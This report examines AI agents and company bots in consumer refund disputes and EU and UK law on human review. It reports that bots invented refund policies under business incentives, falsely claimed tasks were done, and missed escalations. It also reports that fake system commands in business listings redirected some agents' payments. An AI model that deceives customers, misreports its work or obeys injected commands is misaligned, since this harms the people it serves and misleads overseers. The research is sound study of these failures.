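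In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) tested such attacks in a simulated market built at Microsoft. Agents for up to 100 customers looked for restaurants or contractors among up to 300 businesses, each with its own agent. A purchase counted as a success only if it met all of a customer's requirements. For example, a customer who wants an $11 dish and outdoor seating values the two together at about $22. She gains about $11 if her agent finds both at the normal price, and loses the $11 she paid if the restaurant has no outdoor seating.

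Some businesses put fake awards, invented reviews or false system commands in their descriptions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost all of these tactics, but the false commands often redirected every payment made by GPT-4o and two small open models. The trick that was so successful in the competition may therefore work less well on newer agents.

A second weakness persisted even in better models. Agents chose the first proposal they received between 60% and 100% of the time, and almost never the third. Sonnet 4.5, which was very hard to manipulate, took the first offer every time in some conditions. Taking the first offer does no harm when all the offers are equally good, but an agent that doesn't wait for the others can't compare them. Longer lists of businesses also led to worse purchases. With 100 search results instead of three, customers' total gains fell by 4.3% under GPT-4o and by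 44% under GPT-5, which ran with minimal reasoning.

With accurate search results, the best models came close to the ideal outcome, so the market worked reasonably well for most customers. Bansal and colleagues still recommend that agents assist people rather than replace them in high-stakes transactions. The agents' habit of taking the first offer is the most worrying result for disputes. No one has tested this directly, but if the hotel site's bot opens with a 60-euro voucher, Ana's agent might accept it and report the matter settled.

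### Refund disputes between agents

The 2025 paper *Evaluating Behavioral Alignment in Conflict Dialogue* is one of the few studies in which models argue about a refund. It compares simulated disputes with human ones. In the disputes, a buyer has paid $75 for a Kobe Bryant championship jersey for a terminally ill nephew, and the buyer and seller argue over the refund, negative reviews and apologies.

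People walked away without a deal in 13% of disputes. Claude 3.7 Sonnet never did, GPT-4.1 did in 22%, and Gemini 2.0 Flash did in 53%. Gemini's disputes also lasted 11.6 rounds on average, compared with 5.5 for people. A low walk-away rate isn't necessarily good, since an agent can end a dispute by giving in. But the rates varied widely even though the case was identical and all three were respectable models in early 2025. Whether a customer gets a settlement may depend on which model she or the company uses.

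A company's bot may also have a reason to mislead customers. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) tested 18 models on 112 customer-service cases, including refunds, billing disputes and health-insurance claims. In 64 cases, the customer was entitled to what she asked for. The researchers first asked the model a neutral question about the customer's rights, and scored the conversation only if the model answered correctly. They then gave the model a private business goal that favoured refusal, without telling it to lie. The model dealt with an AI customer that could look up the policy.

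In one example, a customer is owed a refund to her card, and the bot invents a rule about opened packages to deny it. Some models rarely made false claims under this pressure, while others made them in several areas of service. Made-up policies were the most common kind of lie in five of the eight areas. Most models lied more when explicitly told to lie, and training for honesty made them lie less.

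The AI customer could check any claim, but how often it checked depended on how much it trusted the bot. A trusting consumer agent might therefore accept an invented rule and tell its user that she has no case. An employee who opened the real policy could correct this. But employees also work for the company, and the experiment has no human comparison group, so it can't show that people would be more honest under the same incentive.

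Ng, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?*, studied how bots handle complaints when nobody has told them to refuse. They built 2,500 scenarios from real complaints on X about airlines, hotels, restaurants, shops and delivery or ride services. The bot saw the company's records, but the simulated customer revealed her side only gradually. The conversation continued until she accepted a resolution or gave up.

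In the hotel cases, 5% of customers gave up on GPT-5 and 42% gave up on Gemini 2.5 Flash. Bots often offered compensation before they understood the complaint, and an early voucher can close a case before any person or AI has worked out what went wrong. Offering larger amounts didn't reliably help. Gemini offered three times as much as Llama 3.3 70B in the hotel cases and still lost more customers. Ng and colleagues also tried giving models a written procedure, which raised the quality score of every model they tried it on. GPT-5 was the judge, and its own score rose from 3.45 to 3.92 out of 5.

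### When a bot should hand over to a person

The best-known tests of company bots belong to the tau-bench family, in which a model plays a service representative for an airline, a shop or a phone company. The model must follow a written policy and use the company's tools while dealing with a simulated customer. Under the phone-company policy in *τ²-Bench* (2025), the bot should deny requests that break the rules, and it should transfer a customer to a person "if and only if" it can't handle the request with the actions available to it.

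Under a rule like this, Ana would never reach a person. Her request breaks the policy for the rate on record, so the bot should deny it. If the bot assumes the record is correct, it has no grounds for treating her case as outside its scope.

In an airline example from *XYEval* (2026), a customer demands a refund for a flight that has already taken place. The bot correctly says that the policy forbids it, but transfers the call when the customer insists on a supervisor. *XYEval* treats the transfer as surrender to an aggressive user. Across the *τ²-Bench* tasks, bad advice from users cut the performance of three models by 26% to 37%. A general warning in the bot's instructions reduced the drop to between 7% and 20%.

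Refusing that transfer makes sense as a way to save staff time, because a supervisor couldn't refund a completed flight either. But a customer with a legal right to human contact would be entitled to it. A company that trains its bot to score well on such a test could teach it to refuse the requests that the law protects.

The scores also depend on details of how the tests are set up. *When Should Service Agents Reconsider?* (2026) cites earlier audits in which small ambiguities in a policy or in the definition of success changed whether a bot passed. In *MM-tau-p²* (2026), a bot can follow the right steps and hand the customer to a person but still get no credit for resolving the problem.

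Bots also fail to escalate when they should. *Auditing Escalation Reliability in Healthcare LLM Agents* (2026) used 400 simulated episodes from healthcare administration. In some, the information was clean. In others, it was missing, out of date or contradictory, or a risk appeared late. The models did well on the clean episodes but frequently missed escalations in the others. They did much better with outdated summaries than with contradictions, where some models answered as if there were no conflict. Ana's case involves a contradiction between a booking page and a database. Hotel refunds are very different from healthcare, but this is the kind of case in which one would expect a bot to carry on when it should stop.

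There is no general rate of wrong or missed escalations, partly because models differ widely. *Act or Escalate?* (2026) tested models on tasks such as loan approval and content moderation, for which the researchers had records of human decisions. Overconfident models acted when they should have deferred to a person, and underconfident ones escalated cases they could have handled. The right balance between acting and escalating depends on how much an error costs compared with staff time, and a wrongly refused refund may cost the company very little.

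Bots can hand customers over to humans much better when their designers make the handover a main goal. *Helping Customers in Distress* (2026) describes a bot that questions distressed customers and routes them to the right place. In testing, more than 90% of its handovers were justified. It also made more than 90% of the handovers it should have made, which means up to one in ten customers who needed a person might not have got one. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026), a field experiment in Alibaba's customer service, separates technical escalations from emotional ones and from those that a human initiated. A rule that escalates only when a request is outside the bot's scope would miss many of the emotional ones.

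A bot can also report success when nothing has happened. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) collected 616 such cases from *τ²-Bench*. False success rates ranged from 13% to 89% across models, apparently as a share of failed tasks. Qwen3-Max-Thinking, a reasoning model, reached 79% on *τ²-Bench*, and its reasoning tended to justify the claim instead of checking it. If the hotel site's bot falsely tells Ana's agent that the refund is on its way, the agent will probably stop pursuing it. Ana may find out weeks later if she checks her bank statement.

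### Which failures call for a person

A person or a few lines of code would quickly detect that an agent had exceeded its budget or paid more than the listed price. Liang and Xu recommend an automatic profit check for weaker models. These mistakes are therefore a poor argument for a right to a human decision maker, especially now that the best models seldom make them.

Stopping an endless loop doesn't strictly require a person either, because a company can limit the number of messages, but the effect depends on what happens at the limit. Zhu and colleagues counted a negotiation that ran out of rounds as a rejection, which is reasonable when nobody has bought the car yet. In Ana's dispute, the same rule would let the hotel site win by repeating itself. The limit would protect her if reaching it sent her case to human review.

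The case for involving a person is stronger when the two sides disagree about facts or rules, such as whether Ana's booking page or the site's record is correct, or whether a rule the bot quoted exists. Human contact alone would not settle either question, so Ana would need human review.

People don't seem to have a general advantage over AI models in bargaining. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2026), published by Google DeepMind, tested 216 people and several leading models in the same trading games. The two groups achieved similar total gains, though with different strategies. A customer who asks for a human in the hope of getting a better negotiator may therefore not get one.

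Many of the failures in these experiments would never reach a reviewer, because the user doesn't know about them. The Haiku sellers thought their deals were fair. An agent that has accepted the first voucher, revealed its user's limit or relied on an invented policy may tell her that everything went well. A right to human review that the customer has to request would not help her. She would need to see what the two systems told each other, or the company would have to check some closed cases without being asked. Such checks may be practical, at least for finding false reports of success. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, simple text classifiers found four to eight times as many false reports as the best AI judge for the same amount of human checking.

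Better models will probably reduce the need for human review in routine cases. A stronger consumer agent might detect the contradiction in Ana's booking and send the evidence with its first message, and a stronger company bot might interpret that evidence correctly. But Ana will get the same refusal, only sooner, unless the hotel site lets its bot correct the record and pay her.

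## Article 22 of the GDPR and the right to contest an automated decision

Since 2018, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has given people a right to human intervention in some automated decisions. It applies in every industry, to hotel sites as well as banks. But its standard examples are refused loans and automated recruitment, and it's uncertain whether it covers a refused refund.

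### How Article 22 works

Article 22 applies only if three conditions all hold:

- A company or public body has made a decision about a person.
- The decision rests solely on automated processing, meaning that no person played a real part in it.
- The decision has legal effects for the person or affects her in a similarly significant way.

Such a decision is unlawful unless it falls under one of three exceptions:

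- It is necessary for entering into or performing a contract between the person and the company.
- EU or national law authorises it and protects the person's interests.
- The person has given explicit consent.

A company that relies on a contract or on consent to justify an automated decision must at least let the person obtain human intervention, state her point of view, and contest the decision. When a law authorises the decision, that law must provide the safeguards.

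If the refusal of Ana's refund isn't significant enough, Article 22 doesn't protect her. If it is significant and an exception applies, she can ask for a human to review the decision. If it is significant and no exception applies, the hotel site broke the law by letting its bot refuse the refund when a person should have decided her claim from the start.

In December 2023, the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, held in case C-634/21 (SCHUFA) that Article 22 in principle prohibits the automated decisions it covers, whether or not anyone objects. Some lawyers had thought that it protected only people who invoked it. The ruling matters for customers who leave disputes to an agent, because they may never learn that something went wrong.

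### Scores that settle the outcome

SCHUFA is a German credit agency that sells lenders a score predicting whether a person will repay. A lender turned down a loan applicant with a poor score, and the applicant wanted to know how SCHUFA calculated the score. SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied a number and that the lender had made the decision.

The court ruled that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to grant the loan. Had it ruled otherwise, the applicant couldn't have gotten an explanation from either company, because the lender couldn't explain a score it hadn't calculated and SCHUFA would have owed no explanation for a decision it hadn't made.

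If a score can be a decision, the bot's refusal to refund Ana surely is one. The hotel site had to choose between two conflicting accounts of what she had bought, so it would have a weak case for saying that its bot merely reported what the contract said. EU data protection regulators' 2018 guidelines on Article 22 also treat a speeding fine based purely on camera evidence as automated decision-making, although the camera system only applies a fixed rule.

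The SCHUFA ruling would matter more to Ana if the site hired an outside firm to score refund claims for fraud. If the site's clerks refused nearly every claim with a bad score, the firm itself would probably be making decisions under Article 22, and Ana could ask the firm how it had scored her.

### Employees who only sign off

A company can try to avoid Article 22 by adding an employee to the process. When drivers went to court in Amsterdam over the closure of their accounts for suspected fraud, Uber said that its staff had assessed the software's findings. The district court accepted this in 2021, but the Amsterdam Court of Appeal rejected it in April 2023. Uber hadn't shown how much its employees influenced the decisions, and the appeal court found their role to be little more than symbolic, so it treated the closures as solely automated.

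Similarly, under the regulators' guidelines, the employee must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data.

Ana's case easily meets this condition because no employee of the hotel site looked at her claim. It would still meet it if the site had a clerk click "confirm" on every refusal. But if the clerk compared the booking page with the site's record before refusing, the decision would no longer be solely automated, and Ana would lose the right to contest it under Article 22. She would already have had something close to human review, though she might never learn of it. She can't tell from the outside whether a clerk checked her claim or just clicked, and the two Uber rulings show that even judges can disagree about the same company's process.

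### Whether 400 euros is enough

The third condition is the hardest for Ana. The GDPR gives two examples of significant decisions: the refusal of an online credit application and recruitment without human involvement. The guidelines add decisions about access to health care and education. Their criteria are whether a decision seriously affects someone's circumstances, behaviour or choices, whether its effects last, and whether it excludes or discriminates against people. The guidelines also describe the exact threshold as hard to define.

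A court could easily decide that Ana's case doesn't meet Article 22's threshold. Losing 400 euros once is annoying, but it doesn't change how most people who book hotels live. The bot's refusal doesn't take away her legal claim either, because she can still go to her bank, an ombudsman or a court. And if every refused refund counted as significant, almost every automated transaction in which a customer loses even a few euros would too.

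Ana can argue the opposite in two ways. One is that the refusal has a legal effect, which would make the size of the sum matter less. The guidelines list the cancellation of a contract as a legal effect, and a refusal to repay money due under a contract is arguably similar. Ana can also cite a 2021 case against Ola, another ride-hailing company, in which the Amsterdam District Court held that automatic deductions from drivers' earnings fell under Article 22, partly because they affected the drivers' rights under their contracts. The hotel site is likewise keeping money that Ana says she is owed under her contract. But Ola's drivers depended on their earnings, and a court could limit the ruling to decisions that affect people's livelihoods.

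She also argues that significance depends on the person. In Bulgaria, 400 euros is roughly two-thirds of the monthly minimum wage. The Court of Justice has also dealt with a case about a smaller sum, C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria, in which a phone company refused a customer a contract because of an automated credit check. The contract would have cost 10 euros a month, or 240 euros over two years. However, the case was about how to explain the credit check, not whether the refusal was significant, and being unable to get a phone contract has consequences beyond its price.

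The Court of Justice doesn't seem to have ruled on an ordinary refund. Ana's argument about legal effects is probably her better chance, since the other would require each company to find out how much a customer could afford to lose. If both arguments fail, Article 22 won't cover most of the disputes that people are likely to give to consumer agents, which are often over sums too small to justify hiring a lawyer.

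### Whether the bot was necessary

If the refusal is significant, the hotel site needs an exception. Consent is unlikely to work, because it has to be explicit and freely given, and accepting a sentence in the booking terms is neither. No law obviously authorises automated refusals of hotel refunds, which leaves the contract exception.

In their guidelines, the regulators interpret necessity narrowly. An automated decision isn't necessary if the company could reach the same goal by an effective but less intrusive method. They accept that large volumes can justify automation, for instance when an employer receives far too many job applications to read. A big hotel site could say the same about cancellations. Ana could answer that a bot can pay the clear claims and sort the rest, and that a person is needed only for refusals the customer disputes with evidence. That seems right to me under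 the current guidelines.

The Commission wants to settle the matter in companies' favour. Its Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital laws, dates from 19 November 2025, according to the European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal*. For Article 22, it would make two changes:

- The text would no longer give people a right not to be subject to such decisions. It would say that companies may make them, but only in the same three situations as now.
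- The contract exception would apply even if a person could have made the decision instead.

Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package*, a law firm's summary, treats the amendment as a refinement. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objects that it moves Article 22 away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. The first change may matter less than EDRi fears, since "only" still limits automated decisions to the three situations. The second would hurt Ana more, because she could no longer argue that the bot was unnecessary on the grounds that a clerk could have handled her claim. She would still have the right to human intervention, but she would have to ask for it.

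The Council of the EU, which represents the member states, has resisted the first change. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) found that an early Council text appeared to leave the structure of Article 22 alone. A draft of 21 May 2026 (Council of the EU, 2026) again sets out a right, followed by the three exceptions and the safeguards. But a recital in the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), an introductory passage that guides how courts interpret the law, keeps the Commission's point about contracts. Under the recital, a company may automate a decision that a human could also take. If several automated methods work equally well, the company should choose the least intrusive, but this comparison does not include having a human decide.

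None of this is law yet. The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). Negotiations between the institutions can start only when Parliament has a position too, according to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. A draft report by two parliamentary committees in June largely preserved the safeguards on automated decisions, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026). It left out some issues because the political groups disagreed on them, as EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus is going on summer break your rights are not* reported. By 7 December, Parliament had paused its talks over a split within its largest group, the centre-right EPP, according to *Digital Omnibus*, a page by the Swedish business confederation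 Svenskt Näringsliv, which wants further simplification. For now, Ana can rely on Article 22 as it has stood since 2018.

### Britain's replacement

The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, but its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with new rules, which took effect in February 2026. They go further than the Commission's proposal, letting a British company use software to make significant decisions on almost any of the usual legal grounds for using personal data. Only decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records, still need one of the three exceptions.

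In return, the safeguards cover every significant decision that software makes alone. The company must tell the person about the decision and let her comment on it, obtain human intervention, and contest the outcome. Under the Act, a decision is solely automated if there was no "meaningful human involvement" in it, which is roughly what the Amsterdam appeal court required of Uber.

If Ana lived in Britain and the refusal of her refund counted as significant, she could therefore ask for a human without arguing over whether the bot was necessary, but she could not claim that a person should have decided from the start. If the refusal didn't count as significant, she would be no better off than in the EU. But British ministers can make regulations about which decisions are significant, so they could settle whether refusing a 400-euro refund qualifies without waiting for a court.

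### What the human has to do

Suppose Ana's case passes every test and she asks for human intervention. Article 22 doesn't describe what must happen next, so the hotel site could have an employee repeat the bot's refusal and claim that this counted as human intervention.

The guidelines require much more. The employee must be able to change the decision and must thoroughly assess all the relevant data, including anything new the customer has supplied, which in effect is human review. The guidelines don't bind courts, but the text of Article 22 supports the same reading, since a right to contest a decision would be of little use if nobody who heard the objection could act on it.

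Article 22 sets no specific deadline for the new decision and doesn't require an independent reviewer, so the employee can work for the same department that wrote the refund rule. It also doesn't entitle Ana to a conversation, which EU consumer rules address separately.

### Getting an explanation

To contest a decision well, Ana has to know how the site reached it. The GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in decisions covered by Article 22. In February 2025, the Court of Justice ruled in the Dun & Bradstreet case that a company must tell people, in a form they can understand, which of their data it used and how it used them to reach the result. A complex formula isn't enough, but an explanation of how different data would have changed the result may be. If the company claims that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must show the disputed information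 to a regulator or court, which weighs the two sides' interests.

This would help Ana a great deal. She would learn from a proper explanation that the bot refused because the site had recorded her rate as non-refundable, and that it would have paid her if the rate had been flexible. She would then know that the dispute was about one database field. She could also use the GDPR's separate right to have inaccurate personal data corrected, which applies however small the sum. The site would probably answer that the field accurately records the rate it sold her, so this route may lead back to the same disagreement.

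An agent that demands explanations too aggressively could harm a consumer's case. The GDPR already lets a company charge for or refuse clearly unfounded or excessive requests, including those under Article 22. Under the Council's May draft, repetition isn't automatically excessive but may indicate an abusive intention. One of the draft's examples of abuse is requesting personal data while offering to withdraw the request in return for some benefit. A consumer agent that wrote "refund the 400 euros and we will drop our data request" would closely fit that example.

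Article 86 of the EU's AI Act contains another right to an explanation. It covers decisions based on the output of certain high-risk AI systems, such as those used for hiring or credit scoring. The person affected can ask what role the AI played and what the main elements of the decision were. Unlike Article 22, Article 86 can apply even if a human made the final decision, but it doesn't give anyone the right to a new decision.

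Article 86 was due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Parliament (2026) adopted amendments to the AI Act that June, and the Council gave its final approval later that month, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The amendments postpone the main duties for these high-risk systems to December 2027. The Commission's original proposal did not delay Article 86, so the right appears to have applied since August. It may have little effect before December 2027, because the delay also covers the rules that determine which systems are high-risk. Hotel refunds aren't on the high-risk list, so Article 86 doesn't help Ana, whichever date applies.

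### When Ana's agent accepts the outcome

So far, the bot has refused. Suppose instead that it offers a 60-euro voucher, and Ana's agent accepts and tells her the matter is settled. She then wants a person at the hotel site to review her claim to the other 340 euros.

The site can argue that there is no longer any decision to contest, because a settlement is an agreement between two sides and Ana chose the agent that made it for her. On this view, she was no more subject to a decision than a traveller who accepts a voucher at the front desk. The site can also fairly say that companies would have little reason to offer customers' agents anything if customers could reopen any settlement by asking for a human.

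Ana can argue that the bot still decided, on its own and using her data, to pay 60 euros instead of 400. Whether Article 22 applies depends on whether a person took a real part in the company's decision, and the customer's software agent doesn't count as a person. She could also cite SCHUFA, in which the court interpreted "decision" broadly to prevent a gap in protection. If an agent's acceptance were enough to rule out Article 22, a company could escape it by attaching a small voucher to every refusal. The Microsoft experiments suggest that this might work, since the agents in them usually accepted the first offer they received.

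Both arguments have some merit because they concern different events. The refusal to pay 400 euros was a decision when the bot made it, and the later deal doesn't change how the bot reached it. Whether the deal ended Ana's claim is mostly a question of contract law and depends on what she had authorised. She would have a poor case for a review if she had told her agent to accept anything above 50 euros, and a better one if she had told it to recover the full 400 euros, though the site may have had no way of knowing her instructions.

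The provider of Ana's agent, such as OpenAI or Meta, may also bear some responsibility, since its software chose the voucher over continuing the dispute and no person took part in that choice either. Ana might be able to demand human intervention from the provider if it counts as a controller, the GDPR's term for whoever determines why and how to use personal data. The provider would probably reply that it was only following her instructions. If she won that argument, one of its employees could review what the agent had done, but only the hotel site could pay her the remaining 340 euros.

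## EU consumer rules on human contact and the proposed Digital Fairness Act

A customer can use Article 22 of the GDPR only if she shows that an automated decision affected her significantly. EU consumer law has several rules on reaching a person that contain no such test, so they can apply even though Ana is disputing only 400 euros. The most detailed of these rules cover only financial services, so her position depends heavily on what she bought. In November 2026, the European Commission proposed a law that would require access to human customer service more widely.

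### Financial services and consumer credit

Directive 2023/2673 covers financial services sold at a distance, such as a savings account opened on a website. Member states have had to apply it since 19 June 2026. Directive 2023/2225 covers most consumer loans of up to 100,000 euros, online or at a branch, and member states have had to apply it since 20 November 2026. Both give consumers a right to "human intervention", but the term means something different in each.

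| | Financial services sold at a distance | Consumer credit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trigger | The company uses online tools, such as a chatbot or automated adviser | The lender's credit check involves automated processing of personal data |
| Stage | Before the contract, and afterwards "in justified cases" | When the consumer applies for credit |
| What the person must do | Deal with the consumer in the language of the pre-contract information | Explain the credit check, hear the consumer's view and, if she asks, review the check and the lending decision |
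| Remedy | National penalties, but no right to a new decision | A review of the decision, access to out-of-court dispute resolution, and national penalties |

The right to reach a person in Directive 2023/2673 is part of an article on explaining financial products. Suppose an automated adviser recommends a pension plan, and a customer wants to know what happens if she stops paying into it. She can insist on asking a person. That person needs to understand the plan but does not need the authority to change a decision, so in most cases the right provides only human contact.

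The consumer credit directive comes much closer to human review. The credit check only has to involve automated processing for the rule to apply, so a lender can't escape it by having an employee approve every refusal. This avoids an argument that troubled the courts in the Uber cases. The lender must also tell rejected applicants that it used automated processing, that they have a right to a human assessment, and how to contest the decision. The directive doesn't guarantee that the reviewer will be independent of whoever made the original decision, and it doesn't give applicants a right to the loan.

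News reports have made these rights sound broader than they are. Wilson's *EU gives consumers right to talk to human instead of AI chatbot*, published by the Irish radio station Newstalk on 3 July 2026, reported that "shoppers" would soon be able to ask for a person. It attributed the change to EU rules that Ireland's Department of Finance was implementing, but did not name the rules.

The rules were almost certainly those in Directive 2023/2673, because a finance ministry was responsible for them, the deadline had passed two weeks earlier, and the right concerned chatbots. The consumer credit directive was also due to take effect, but its right to human intervention concerns credit checks. If this identification is correct, a Newstalk listener who bought shoes online gained no new right to speak to a person.

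### The same dispute about a loan

Suppose Ana had taken out a loan online instead of booking a room. The lender's website advertised free cancellation, but its records show a 400-euro cancellation fee. She cancels, the lender charges the fee, and its bot denies her a refund.

Ana would first look to Directive 2023/2673. Since she has already signed the contract, she needs a "justified case". The directive's recitals give examples such as a consumer in serious difficulty or one who needs further explanation of the terms. A conflict between the advertisement and the lender's records fits the second example well.

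However, the lender has a good argument that Ana has to rely on the consumer credit directive instead. Directive 2023/2673 is meant as a safety net, and where a more specific EU law has its own rules on explaining a product, as the consumer credit directive does, those rules generally take priority. The credit directive's right to a person applies only to credit checks, and the fee has nothing to do with whether Ana could repay the loan. If the lender is right, she would have no right to a human under either directive.

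Even if Ana won that argument, the lender would only have to provide a person to explain the fee. That person could agree that the website was confusing but have no power to return the 400 euros.

Ana would have much stronger rights if the lender's software had refused her the loan. She could find out how the credit check had worked, point out that it had missed part of her income, and ask for a review of the decision. The strongest right to human review in EU consumer law covers a lender's refusal to give her credit, but not its refusal to return her own money.

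Ana may have a faster remedy that doesn't require anyone's help. Consumers can usually withdraw from a credit agreement within 14 days without giving a reason, although they must repay the loan with interest for the days they had the money. If Ana acted in time, she could withdraw instead of using the lender's cancellation terms and avoid the fee. She has no such right for her hotel booking, because the EU's general right to withdraw from online purchases excludes accommodation for specific dates.

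### Reaching the hotel site

For the room itself, Ana has to rely on more general rules. Under the Consumer Rights Directive, which covers most online purchases, a company must give its phone number and email address before the customer buys. The customer must be able to contact the company quickly and communicate with it efficiently.

The directive doesn't explicitly require a human to answer. In a 2019 case about Amazon, the Court of Justice ruled under an earlier version of the directive that a company could offer other channels, such as online chat, instead of a phone line, as long as they allowed direct and efficient communication. Ana could argue that a bot that repeats the same refusal isn't efficient. The hotel site would say that its bot answers within seconds and that she simply dislikes the answer.

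A clearer rule applies if the site is an intermediary that lists rooms for many hotels. Article 12 of the Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms, requires such a site to give users a way to contact it that does not rely solely on automated tools. This duty is separate from the Act's rules on appeals against platform decisions. A hotel chain that sells only its own rooms would not be an intermediary, so Ana's right to reach an employee may depend on whose website she used.

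The *Digital Fairness Act Series*, a guide for companies on the legal blog Inside Privacy, also advises that a chatbot cannot be the only contact channel in the EU. But an employee Ana reaches through another channel may have no more authority than the chatbot.

Under the Consumer Rights Directive, the information a company must provide before an online purchase, including the conditions for ending the contract, becomes part of the contract. A screenshot of the words "free cancellation" could therefore help Ana's claim more than a phone call.

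### Spain's customer service law

Spain has gone further with Law 10/2025, a general law on customer service. Parliament passed it in December 2025 and gave companies a year to adapt. It covers large companies in any industry, including those with at least 250 employees, and companies of any size that provide basic services such as energy, transport and telecoms.

These companies can't use automated systems as their only form of customer service. A customer who asks for a person must get one. When customers request a person by phone, companies must answer 95% of the calls within three minutes on average, which doesn't guarantee that wait to any individual caller. The law also sets a general deadline of 15 working days for resolving complaints.

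If Ana lived in Spain and the hotel site were large enough, she could reach an employee fairly quickly. The deadline would probably help her more than the phone line, since the site couldn't let the exchange between its bot and her agent run for months. But a company can follow every step of Spain's complaint-handling rules and still refuse to pay, and the law doesn't guarantee that the employee who answers can override the rate in the database.

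### The gap between industries

These rules leave large gaps. A customer choosing a pension online can ask for a person, and so can a Spanish customer of a large retailer. In a country without a law like Spain's, a customer of the same retailer may have only the general duty of efficient communication.

The European Commission examined the problem in its Fitness Check, a review of three major consumer directives published in October 2024. According to the text of the Commission's new proposal, the *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), the review found that the directives were still necessary but had gaps that affected consumers and businesses. According to Inside Privacy, one of these gaps is that consumers have no cross-industry right to demand human contact when a company uses an AI chatbot.

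Regulators and advisers had expected the EU to act. In *Public consultation*, the Finnish consumer authority KKV cited a pressing need for clear and general ground rules as AI spread through areas such as customer service. Lewis Silkin's *European Commission consults on Digital Fairness Act* (2025) noted that the Commission's July 2025 public consultation listed customer service chatbots among the problems with digital contracts, along with subscriptions that are hard to cancel. Gartner predicted that the EU might make a "right to talk to a human" mandatory by 2028.

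### Human customer service in the Digital Fairness Act

The Commission published its proposal for the Digital Fairness Act on 11 November 2026. The Act would replace the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, the EU's 2005 law against misleading and aggressive selling. It would also add rules on manipulative website design, subscriptions, influencers, and AI agents that buy things for consumers.

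The Act would also "ensure access to human customer service", according to Xinhua's *EU proposes stronger online consumer protections, direct fining powers* (2026), which lists this with the provisions on subscriptions. Consumers would then have human contact but not necessarily human review. The Brussels Times' *EU unveils plan to ban dark patterns and addictive digital designs* (2026) reports that the Commission wants consumers to have the same protection online as offline. A guest at a hotel's front desk can usually ask for the manager, so equal protection online would arguably include access to someone with a manager's authority.

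The Act could make it harder for companies to hide how to reach a person. Its general ban on deceptive or manipulative online interfaces would apply to any company with an online interface, including a hotel chain that sells its own rooms. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) explains that the similar ban in the Digital Services Act covers only online platforms.

The Act would also list ten manipulative designs that are always illegal. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, says the list includes repeated attempts to make people reverse their decisions. A bot that responds to every request for a person with "Are you sure? I can help with that" comes close to this, but regulators would have to decide whether asking for a person counts as a protected decision.

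Companies also couldn't use their interfaces to get around the new digital rules. *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) lists a ban on any conduct that undermines compliance with the chapter on digital fairness. If the duty to provide human service is in that chapter, as the subscription rules are, a company couldn't satisfy it with a phone number hidden deep in its menus.

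The Commission could fine companies up to 6% of their worldwide annual turnover for infringements that are widespread across the EU. Ana's case alone wouldn't qualify, but a booking site that kept customers from reaching its staff in most member states might. Ana would benefit less directly, because the fine wouldn't refund her room.

The proposal comes with a separate directive that would amend the Consumer Rights Directive and the EU's privacy rules for electronic communications. The Commission says its changes to the Consumer Rights Directive are targeted and meant to reduce companies' administrative burden while maintaining consumer protection. The package would remove Article 16e of that directive, which covers manipulative interfaces in financial services, because the Act's general ban would cover them. The right to human intervention in financial services is in Article 16d.

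### What could happen to Spain's three minutes

The Act could conceivably weaken the rights of Spanish consumers. The current directive on unfair practices generally prevents member states from adopting stricter rules on the matters it covers. The new Act would be a regulation, so it would apply directly in all 27 countries. Dolejš writes in *Evropská komise předložila návrh Digital Fairness Act* that member states would have only limited room for stricter rules.

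A large company could then argue that the EU had settled how much access to human staff consumers should have, and that Spain could no longer enforce its three-minute limit on phone waits. Spain would reply that waiting times are a separate matter from whether a person is available at all. The final wording could prevent this dispute by allowing countries to set stricter service standards. Without such a clause, a rule that helps consumers in most of the EU might weaken the protection Spanish consumers already have.

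Parliament and the Council must first agree on a text, and the rules would apply 12 months after it enters into force. The Digital Services Act took almost two years to get from proposal to entry into force. At the same pace, the Digital Fairness Act would enter into force in autumn 2028 and apply from autumn 2029. Gartner's forecast could therefore prove technically correct, because the law would be in force by the end of 2028, but customers would not yet be able to use the new right.

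### Rules for consumer agents

The proposal also covers the agents that consumers use. According to *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026), an article by the Irish law firm William Fry on Legal 500, Article 3 defines an "automated system" as software that can take actions and make decisions with legal effects for its user, such as concluding contracts, without human intervention. Dots and Muse would probably qualify when they buy things. Dolejš adds that lawyers expect the definition to include simple shopping tools that follow fixed rules.

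Under Article 26, when a consumer first uses such an agent, the company offering it must have her choose how much freedom to give it. She can confirm every contract, confirm only those that meet criteria she sets (such as a maximum price), or let the agent act alone. She can change her choice at any time. Before asking her to confirm a contract, the agent must show her the price, the seller's identity and other basic information.

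A stricter rule applies to conflicts of interest. If the agent's provider is paid for proposing a contract, or has another conflict involving the seller, the agent must disclose this and get the user's confirmation, even if the user chose to let it act alone. An agent that earns a commission on each booking would therefore have to ask every time, unlike one funded entirely by subscriptions.

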